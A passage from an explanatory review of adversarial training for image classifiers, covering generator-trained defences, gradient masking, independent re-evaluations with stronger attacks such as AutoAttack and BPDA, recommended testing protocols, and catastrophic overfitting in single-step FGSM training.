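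However, the second of these results also shows that using a real gradient isn't enough to prevent collapse. The image-only version of FGSM-SDI still took a real gradient step from its starting point, but its classifier collapsed, as did the classifier trained with random-start FGSM. In both cases, the starting point didn't depend on the classifier's current gradient, and the classifier could become robust to single steps from such points without becoming robust in general. The versions that avoided collapse on the same long schedule used a second gradient to choose the starting point, as two-step PGD does.

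Training with one gradient does not always fail. Jiang and colleagues' one-gradient generator does not end with a real gradient step, yet its classifier kept 47.72% accuracy under PGD-100. Random-start FGSM also did not fail on the 30-epoch schedule. Robustness therefore depends on the number of gradients, the length of training, and how the attacker uses each gradient.

Training can also produce some robustness when the generator receives no gradient. With Wang and Yu's image-only generator, the classifier reached 44.28% accuracy under PGD-10, while with Jiang and colleagues' it had almost none under PGD-20. Wang and Yu updated their generator five times per batch and restrained the classifier with a penalty, but Jiang and colleagues did neither. They attribute their failure to missing gradient information, but some of it may have come from training the generator too little. They also report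 that the generator's training was unstable.

Ranking the methods by the table is risky because the studies differ. Three of them report the accuracy of a PGD-trained wide network on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, and the figures range from 47.04%, quoted by Jiang and colleagues, to 55.07%, from Jia and colleagues' own run. That eight-point range is larger than most of the gains from the learned attackers. Jia and colleagues' ordinary PGD training even beat the two-step version of Jiang and colleagues' method, which scored 54.32% under the same number of steps. It also beat A2 under AutoAttack, 51.67% to 48.36%, on the same architecture.

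Such differences arise partly from the choice of checkpoint. PGD-trained networks often lose robustness late in training. Jia and colleagues report the best checkpoint, whereas others report the lowest of several runs. On an 18-layer network, Xu and colleagues measured 52.79% for the best checkpoint of PGD training and 44.44% for the last. The CW implementations, step sizes and starting points also differ.

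Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems, and they show a modest benefit from the learned part. With ten gradients per perturbation, learning added one or two points over PGD. With two gradients, it added about four points under AutoAttack, though the PGD baseline was limited to small steps. That gain was enough for FGSM-SDI to match ten-step PGD training under AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, in less than a third of the training time.

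## Outside tests of published defences with stronger attacks

Nearly all the results for generator-trained classifiers come from the researchers who proposed the methods and chose the attacks. Between 2018 and 2024, other groups re-tested dozens of published defences and found most of them less robust than reported. Only one of the re-tested networks was clearly trained with a generator, but the other cases show which kinds of evidence remain valid under stronger attacks.

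### How gradients become useless

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can make its gradients less useful to an attacker, and presents an attack for each.

Gradients are "shattered" when the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient is zero, although a slightly larger change would flip an entry. The answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and swaps in a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If the defence is a filter g whose output stays close to its input, the simplest approximation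 ignores the filter's derivative altogether:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well worked far worse and failed completely against some defences.

Random gradients come from defences that resize the image by a random amount, say, or switch off random neurons. A perturbation computed for one random draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k draws t₁ to t_k at every step:

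$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Ten draws per step were enough to bring a defence that switches off neurons to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long optimisation loop on each image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies one factor per step of the loop, so over 100 steps the product is less than 0.00003 if every factor is 0.9 and almost 14,000 if every factor is 1.1. The attacker can avoid the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z.

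A generator-trained classifier normally has none of these components, because at test time it is an ordinary differentiable network. Any masking is learned in training, like the distorted gradients of FGSM-trained networks, whereas Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that comes from the design. Since BPDA has no non-differentiable step to replace and EOT has no randomness to average over, an attacker has to search longer, change the loss, or use an attack that doesn't need gradients.

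Five symptoms suggest masking of either kind:

- A single-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

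The Universal Adversarial Augmenter of 2025 showed the first symptom on two datasets. A defence that shows none of the five symptoms may still mask its gradients.

### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They excluded two defences with proofs and one, ensemble adversarial training, that claimed only black-box robustness. They kept to the perturbation budget stated in each paper and ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

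Seven of the nine defences tested relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean images before classification, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 9%. The accuracy of a defence that randomly resizes and pads ImageNet images fell from 32.8% to zero.

Athalye and colleagues' partial success was against Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. They found adversarial examples among the images its GAN can produce. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest such image it can find, so a perfect search would return these examples unchanged and the classifier would get them wrong. The remaining accuracy therefore depends on the search being inexact, which makes it weak evidence that the defence is secure.

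The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and his co-authors kept 47% accuracy under attack. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% at about half the usual perturbation budget, where PGD training keeps more than 70%, but its creators had claimed little more than 15%.

Thermometer encoding is the most instructive case for learned attackers because it was combined with adversarial training. Ordinary PGD can't run on the encoded values, so the training used seven steps of a substitute attack. The resulting network kept 80% accuracy under that substitute, but it had adapted to a weak attacker. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that PGD training achieves without the encoding. In the original results, examples transferred from another network had already lowered accuracy to 67%, which was a warning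 sign because a black-box attack was beating the white-box one.

### Claimed and re-measured accuracy

AutoAttack needs no tuning, which made it practical to re-test defences on a larger scale. In 2020 Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. They used the original weights when available and otherwise retrained the networks with the published code. Of 49 networks without random components, 48 scored lower than their papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight.

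The table below gives CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, at a budget of 8/255. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation are fast methods that build perturbations from differences between images' internal features. Bilateral adversarial training, also designed for speed, changes the labels as well as the images. "Early-stopped PGD" ends training before robustness declines.

| Training | Clean | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
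|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Early-stopped PGD | 85.34 | 58 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 61.37 | 53.42 |
| Jang and colleagues' generator | 78.91 | 37.40 | 37.76 | 34.96 | 44.33 | 34.95 |
| Random-start FGSM | 83.34 | 46.06 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 53.32 | 43.21 |
| "Free" training, Shafahi and colleagues | 86.11 | 46.19 | 43.66 | 41.64 | 51.95 | 41.47 |
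| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 66.77 | 26.93 |

The generator-trained network of Jang and colleagues lost 2.5 points under the stronger attacks, about as much as the PGD-trained ones. It had little gradient masking, and the original claim was nearly right. Its robustness was still low, nine points below that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The comparison is unfair to the generator, because Jang and colleagues used a small 20-layer ResNet and the other network is a wide 34-layer one. When Xiong and Hsieh compared the two methods on the same architecture, the generator also trailed PGD training, but only slightly on the wider network.

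The same generator did worse on MNIST. Jang and colleagues had claimed 94.61% robust accuracy, five points more than for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training. Under AutoAttack, the network trained with the generator kept 87.99% and the PGD-trained network 88.50%. Square Attack, the only gradient-free attack in the set, reduced the generator-trained network's accuracy to 88.00% by itself, while the best gradient-based attack left 93.56%. Square Attack was at least as strong as the gradient-based attacks on all nine MNIST networks in the study, so the pattern isn't specific to training with learned attackers, but the gap was widest for this network.

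Fast training alone didn't make a defence fail. Random-start FGSM and "free" training, which uses each gradient to update both the image and the weights, lost three to five points. The three methods at the bottom of the table lost 24 to 40 points and were then less robust than the older PGD-trained network they had appeared to beat.

The accuracy measured for these defences depended on the loss the attack used. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the interpolation-trained network kept 71.40% accuracy, more than its creators had claimed. Switching to the DLR loss lowered that to 49.40%, and targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it to 37.54%. With the same changes, the accuracy of the network trained with feature scattering fell from 64.42% to 48.96% and then to 37.29%. For the network of Mądry and his co-authors, the changes made a difference of about two points. A large gap between the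 accuracies measured with different losses is therefore a useful sign that an attack's result can't be trusted.

Square Attack alone would not have exposed the problem, since it left the interpolation-trained network at 66.88% accuracy. It still lowered accuracy further than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did, even though it has no access to gradients. On the first five networks in the table, Square Attack was weaker than Auto-PGD by four to nine points, as one would expect.

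These re-tests cast doubt on two results for generators. PGD tests overstated the robustness of interpolation alone by more than 30 points, which probably explains the implausibly high score that Jiang and colleagues reported after combining interpolation with their generator. Feature scattering, from which Baytaş and Deb took their transport distance, kept more accuracy under AutoAttack than their CIFAR-10 classifier did under 100-step CW.

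The RobustBench leaderboard provides little evidence about adversarial training with generators. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 list had 99 entries. The network of Jang and colleagues ranked 90th, and the list did not include FGSM-SDI or the classifiers of Jiang, Baytaş, or Wang and Yu. FGSM-SDI's good AutoAttack score therefore depends on its creators' own test.

A related method, LAS-AT (2022), does much better. It trains a second network to choose the attack's settings, but still uses gradients for the search itself. On CIFAR-10, it scores 56.26% with a wide 34-layer network. Adversarial weight perturbation, which has no learned attacker, scores 56.17% with the same architecture, so learning brings no visible advantage over a good hand-designed method on this dataset. On CIFAR-100, LAS-AT leads by about two points on RobustBench, 30.77% to 28.86%.

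### Attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same losses, step rules and query limits on every classifier, and follows the gradients or scores the classifier returns. It cannot remove a component that distorts the gradients, or switch to attacking a similar network that is easier to search. A person has to study the defence and work out which of these would help.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested stronger attacks on thirteen defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. Almost all the original papers had included an attack that the defence's creators considered adaptive, but Tramèr's team got past every defence using only known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it.

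Sometimes trivial changes to the attack were enough to lower a defence's accuracy sharply. One defence, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD with a small perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced that to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. The testers then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it reduced accuracy to 0%.

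The defence k-winners-take-all was harder to attack because it is designed to destroy gradients. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a minute change to the image can change which activations are kept and make the loss jump. PGD with 400 steps found adversarial examples more or less by chance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image to estimate the slope of the loss at a larger scale. This attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defence from 50.0% to 0.16%.

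The model would have been far more robust if it had been trained with PGD and without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in several defences and concluded that a model trained against an attack that can't reliably find adversarial examples won't withstand one that can. This conclusion applies directly to training with perturbation generators.

#### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of a more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere (2024). This defence feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. It attaches classifiers to many of the network's layers and combines their answers with a rule called CrossMax, designed to stop any single layer from dominating. It seemed promising because it needed no adversarial training and because the perturbations that attacks found against it looked like the target class, as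 they often do for robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten runs. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the attack.

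| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Examples computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbations on a version of the defence without CrossMax and then applying them to the full defence. CrossMax had been masking gradients more than adding robustness.

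Two checks that need little compute would have signalled a problem earlier. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the randomness fixed. They also ran a test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, which retrains a classifier's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find these examples, but the one in the original evaluation found only 60% of them.

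Zhang and some of his co-authors had also made a mistake in an earlier version of the re-test. Each stage of their attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output rather than from the original image, so perturbations grew to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, who co-created the defence, found the error. The corrected attack saves its images, and a separate program checks them against the originals.

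#### What the leaderboard corrects

RobustBench lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack and also the best known robust accuracy, which accounts for any stronger attack someone has found. By April 2026, several entries had changed substantially.

| Defence and dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Network it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |
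| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 18.50 | 7.40 | – |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already had adversarial training, and the stable neural ODE adds a block that is meant to pull perturbed inputs back to a stable state. Both did better than the original network when tested with AutoAttack, but slightly worse when tested with BPDA or with examples transferred from the original network.

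The best remaining scores are 73.71% on CIFAR-10, from a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, and 42.66% on CIFAR-100, from a 2023 network trained on 50 million synthetic images. A newer attack, MALT, had lowered the CIFAR-100 score by only 0.01 percentage points. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the two columns usually agree to within 0.1 points. This agreement is reassuring for generator-trained classifiers, which are also ordinary networks at test time, but a score may be unchanged only because nobody has tried very hard to lower it.

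### Testing a generator-trained classifier

These cases suggest that a classifier trained on a generator's perturbations should be compared in every test with a PGD-trained network of the same architecture, because several of the results are hard to interpret without one.

A sensible start is PGD with 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, several step sizes and at least five random starts. If accuracy keeps falling as steps are added, as it did for the classifier of Baytaş and Deb, the shorter attacks stopped too early and the last figure is still too high. It is also suspicious if the best step size is twice the budget, because Croce and Hein noticed that this extreme size often worked best on defences with masked gradients. If accuracy levels off, that shows only that this attack can't lower it further. On the interpolation-trained network, accuracy under an attack using cross-entropy loss would have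 levelled off more than 30 points too high.

The tester should repeat the attack with a loss based on logit differences, targeting each wrong class separately, as the full AutoAttack set does. If the new loss lowers accuracy by two or three percentage points, the classifier is behaving like a PGD-trained one. A drop of twenty points means the cross-entropy gradients were misleading and any earlier comparison based on them is invalid.

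Gradient-free search tests whether gradients help the attacker. On CIFAR-10 it should normally find fewer adversarial examples than PGD, and if it finds more, the gradients are probably masked. The search needs many restarts and queries. RobustBench's lower robust accuracy for k-winners-take-all came from 30 restarts of Square Attack, whereas AutoAttack runs it once. Even then, 5,000 queries explore very little of a space with 3,072 pixel values, so failing to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that none exists.

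Transferred examples should come from the PGD-trained control, an undefended network and a second classifier trained with the same kind of generator. The last was the most damaging source in Wang and Yu's tests. If examples from any of these sources fool the defended classifier more often than the white-box attack does, the white-box attack is failing. A lower success rate is little evidence that the white-box attack works, because even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues. They therefore can't refute a claim of 45% robust accuracy.

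Plots of the loss can help to explain a suspicious result. They usually show the loss on a grid spanned by two directions from the clean image, one towards a known adversarial example and the other random. Spikes or a flat area around the clean image would explain why gradient steps fail. A hump just beyond it would suggest that training had changed the loss near the image without removing the errors further out. A smooth plot is limited evidence that the loss is smooth elsewhere, because it covers only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, for a handful of images.

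Training a new generator against the frozen classifier is the most direct test of whether the classifier resists attacks other than the generator it was trained with. The new generator should first have the same design as the old one but different starting weights. If it does far more damage than the old one, the classifier had adapted to the old generator's particular perturbations. If only a generator with a different design or an extra input succeeds, the old design probably could not produce the harmful perturbations. For generators that take noise as input, the test should use many noise draws per image and count an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly on every draw.

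However, a new generator is a poor way to estimate robust accuracy. In Wang and Yu's main CIFAR-10 test, even the strongest generator lowered accuracy less than ten steps of PGD did. Masking can also defeat a new generator, just as it defeats PGD. If the generator fails on the generator-trained classifier but succeeds on the PGD-trained control, masking is a more likely explanation than unusual robustness.

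An attack needs to average gradients over the randomness if the classifier adds noise or transforms its input at test time. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step for such defences, and accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of nine tests. Most generator-trained classifiers are deterministic, so repeated runs on the same image give the same gradient. The tester can still average gradients over slightly shifted copies of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did. If this makes the attack much stronger, the loss surface is jagged.

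The final score should count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. The best single attack reduced the bilaterally trained network's accuracy to 29.10%, but AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 26.93%, because they succeeded on different images. A separate check should confirm that every perturbation is within the budget, and accuracy should fall to zero in a run with a very large budget.

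Withstanding every attack tried so far doesn't confirm that a defence is robust, because only a mathematical proof can rule out every possible attack. RobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 network with a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. The trade-off is that the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

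## Why single-step training can suddenly lose its robustness

Catastrophic overfitting is the best-measured case of a classifier that ends up resisting only the attack it trained on. It mostly affects single-step training. At first, accuracy rises under both FGSM and PGD. Then, often within one epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM jumps. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines the failure for any pair of a weak training attack and a stronger test attack. The classifier overfits to the weak attack rather than to the training images.

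Ordinary overfitting, in which a network does better on its training images than on new ones, also occurs in adversarial training. Late in a run, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. This reduces robustness but rarely eliminates it. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named a more severe failure, catastrophic overfitting, after which a network scores 0% under PGD even on its own training images. The two problems can occur separately. The modified FGSM training in *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) avoided the sudden collapse, but robust test accuracy still declined if training went on too long.

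Label leaking can also inflate accuracy under the training attack, but unlike catastrophic overfitting, it doesn't require robustness to stronger attacks to disappear. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so its perturbation can contain a trace of that label. A classifier that learns to recognise the trace may classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The two effects can occur together. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapsed CIFAR-100 network that scored 47.41% under FGSM but only 39.40% on clean images, which suggests leaking. A collapsed CIFAR-10 network scored 76.62% under FGSM and 80.80% on clean images, so it lacked this sign of leaking. Both networks scored 0.00% under PGD-10.

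### From FGSM to one-step DeepFool

Mądry and colleagues trained a network in 2017 that resisted FGSM but failed completely under PGD. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that such failures depend on small details of the training attack. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD, using ten random starts per image.

| Starting point of the FGSM step | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-50 (%) |
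|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, but a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch was enough to detect it. Wong and colleagues stopped training when they detected the failure and recovered networks with 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD in the two failing cases.

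In both cases, the step moves nearly every pixel value to the edge of the budget. Wong and colleagues therefore suggested that the network becomes robust only at these extreme values. The PGD perturbations that defeated the collapsed networks did tend to lie further inside the budget. But *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andriushchenko and Flammarion later pushed PGD's perturbations to the same extremes during training, and no collapse followed.

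Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested instead that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli did avoid the collapse at a budget of 8/255 by shortening plain FGSM steps to 5/255. But shortening isn't necessary. They also avoided the collapse by leaving out the projection after a random start, which makes perturbations longer, and *Make Some Noise* had similar success with larger perturbations.

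Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also showed that FGSM is not the only attack with this problem. They trained a network with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the smallest change needed to reach the decision boundary. Let m(x) be the margin, meaning the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. With two classes and a linear margin, the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is

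$$\delta=-\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x m(x)\big)$$

DeepFool makes this change slightly longer to cross the boundary. Unlike FGSM's, its step length depends on the image and the classifier.

At a budget of 8/255, the DeepFool-trained network began to lose robustness to PGD-10 at around epoch 36 and had none left by about epoch 65. The FGSM-trained network collapsed at epoch 13, almost within a single epoch. After that collapse, an FGSM perturbation at 20% of full length fooled the network more often than the full-length one, because a new decision boundary had formed along the direction of the step. In the DeepFool-trained network, longer perturbations were still more effective after the loss of robustness, but DeepFool now produced ones that were too short.

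The formula gives one possible explanation. If the margin is 2 and the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 100, DeepFool changes each pixel value by 0.02, or about 5/255. If the gradient at the clean image becomes ten times as large and the margin stays the same, the change shrinks to about 0.5/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed a sudden increase in the size of the loss gradient, but they didn't test whether it caused the shorter perturbations. Their experiment shows that training can suddenly lose its robustness without a fixed step length, but the cause could still be reliance on a single gradient, which DeepFool's one-step version shares with FGSM.

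### The collapse batch by batch

Most studies measure robustness once per epoch, which makes the collapse look instantaneous. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Between one epoch and the next, accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5%. In a repeat run with checkpoints every 25 batches, most of the fall took 75 batches.

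Pan also kept an exponential moving average of the weights, updated after every batch:

$$\bar{w}\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w}+0.0005\,w$$

Here w is the current weights and w̄ is the average. The next table compares the two across the 100 batches in which the collapse occurred. The last row gives the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD-10 attack, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

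| Measurement | Current weights, before | Current weights, after | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine with PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

By the end, FGSM's perturbation was no more similar to PGD's than a random direction would be. The network was therefore training on almost harmless images, which fits the rise in clean accuracy. Three-step PGD also failed to reveal the problem, as accuracy under that attack rose to 86%.

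Across three runs, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 dropped, so it gives some warning. About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these images had smaller margins on average. A second run with a different random seed produced a similar order of failure (rank correlation 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

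The averaged weights would change little during such a short event whatever the new weights were like, because only 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 4.9%, of the average comes from the last 100 updates. Longer runs are better evidence of whether averaging preserves robustness. Among 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from *FastAT Benchmark*, the averaged weights lost their robustness 6 to 24 epochs later in four and kept it until the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, they eventually collapsed in all nine runs.

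### A path with almost the same training loss

To find out why training doesn't correct itself, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the current values:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar{w}+\alpha\,(w-\bar{w}),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the FGSM perturbations at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, so a network that started at 45% would end at 10% to 14%. Most of the drop came after α passed about 0.6.

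A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss. If the loss hardly changes along the direction v from the robust weights to the collapsed ones, then v·∇L is close to zero, and training barely pushes the weights back. Pan concludes that the network drifts from one solution to another with about the same loss, rather than finding a better one.

This conclusion should be treated with caution because the benchmark's training loss uses heavily softened labels, with a smoothing value of 0.4. In the standard form of this technique, the lowest possible loss is 1.44, and guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.30. If Pan's figures include the smoothing, a change of 7.5% from a loss of 1.8 is 0.135, about a sixth of that range. The training loss still changes much less along the path than robustness does, but more than the percentage suggests.

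The path may also be flat only at the start of the collapse. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, found that the loss under FGSM dropped suddenly when their networks collapsed. Training would then have nothing to pull the weights back to their robust values, and the lower loss would also push them further away.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

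If the averaged weights remain robust, copying them back into the network should undo the damage. Pan's rule checks accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the averaged weights replace the current ones. The rule allows five resets per run, at least three epochs apart. The eight-point threshold lies between the largest drop in healthy runs (6.5 points) and the smallest drop at the start of a collapse (9.6 points).

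Pan tested the reset on a more elaborate single-step method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack. All four runs with the reset stayed robust and averaged 50.45%. However, only one of these four triggered the reset, so the other three would have stayed robust without it. The runs with and without the reset also aren't matched pairs, because adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse.

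A controlled comparison on the run that did trigger the reset gives stronger evidence. With a threshold of eight points, the run finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the reset came one epoch later and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at epoch 18 regardless of validation accuracy gave 49.99%. Going back to the average therefore restores robustness, but only if the collapse hasn't yet affected the average too much.

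The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the collapse. With the reset, it reached only 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's averaged FGSM weights. Without a limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan explains that plain FGSM persistently pushes the weights in one direction, which moves the average too. But his mathematical argument for why averaging helps assumes there is no such push, so it fits the more elaborate method better than the plain FGSM he used in his interpolation experiment.

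The reset also works only if the collapse shows up in validation accuracy. One collapsed run kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images, but its accuracy under PGD-50 on the test images fell to 25.6%.

### Four explanations and the experiments behind them

Pan's study describes how the weights move, but other researchers have investigated why FGSM stops working. The table lists four explanations they tested by changing the suspected cause.

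| Suspected cause | Change to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is too curved for a single step | Penalise changes in the gradient within the budget | Prevents collapse in some settings |
| Tiny gradient values change sign | Leave those pixel values out of the FGSM step | Prevents collapse |
| Some image features are easy to learn but fragile | Add such features to the images | Causes collapse at smaller budgets |
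| The network learns a hidden response to the perturbation | Penalise patterns shared within a class, or outlying weights | Prevents collapse |

#### Curvature

FGSM assumes that the loss changes linearly across the budget. Let s be the sign of the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Then

$$L(x+\varepsilon s)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,s^{\top}Hs$$

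FGSM maximises the linear term and ignores the last one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with ε = 8/255 and curvature λ along the step, the last term is about 1.5λ. If λ is negative and large enough in magnitude, the loss rises, then falls before the step is complete. This matches Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that, after the collapse, short FGSM perturbations did more damage than long ones.

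Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which penalises a network when its gradients point in different directions within the budget. It has prevented collapse at 8/255, but at 16/255 it failed in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues. Xie and colleagues had success with a related penalty that pulls together the network's outputs on FGSM and PGD examples. These experiments support the idea that curvature is the immediate reason FGSM fails, but they don't explain why the network becomes so curved.

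#### Tiny gradients

Golgooni and colleagues attribute the collapse to FGSM's use of the sign function. A pixel value moves up by the full step if its gradient is 0.0001 and down by the full step if its gradient is −0.0001, so a slight change in the weights can change the attack abruptly. In their runs, both the weights and the FGSM perturbations changed sharply in the epoch of the collapse.

In their main test, they set the smallest 35% of gradient values for each CIFAR-10 image to zero before taking the sign, and the collapse disappeared. Zeroing these values also shortens the average perturbation, which can prevent collapse by itself. Zeroing a random 35% would have separated the two effects. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also produced the collapse with an ℓ2 budget, where the usual single step scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign. This is further evidence that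 tiny gradients aren't the only cause.

#### Easy but fragile features

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues went further than preventing the collapse and caused it deliberately. They added a faint pattern v(y) to each image, with a different pattern for each class y:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

Each pattern contains only the values 1 and −1, so β is the amount by which it changes each pixel value. Plain FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 images did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. With added patterns, the outcome depended on their strength:

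- If β was much smaller than the budget, the network ignored the patterns and remained about as robust as before.
- If β was much larger, the network could rely on the patterns alone and was highly robust, because the attack couldn't erase them.
- If β was close to the budget, the network collapsed and its accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

In the third case, the patterns identify the class perfectly on clean images but aren't enough under attack, so a robust network must combine them with the original image content. Tests with the patterns removed or assigned to the wrong classes showed that the network used both before the collapse. Afterwards it used only the patterns, as a network with ordinary training would.

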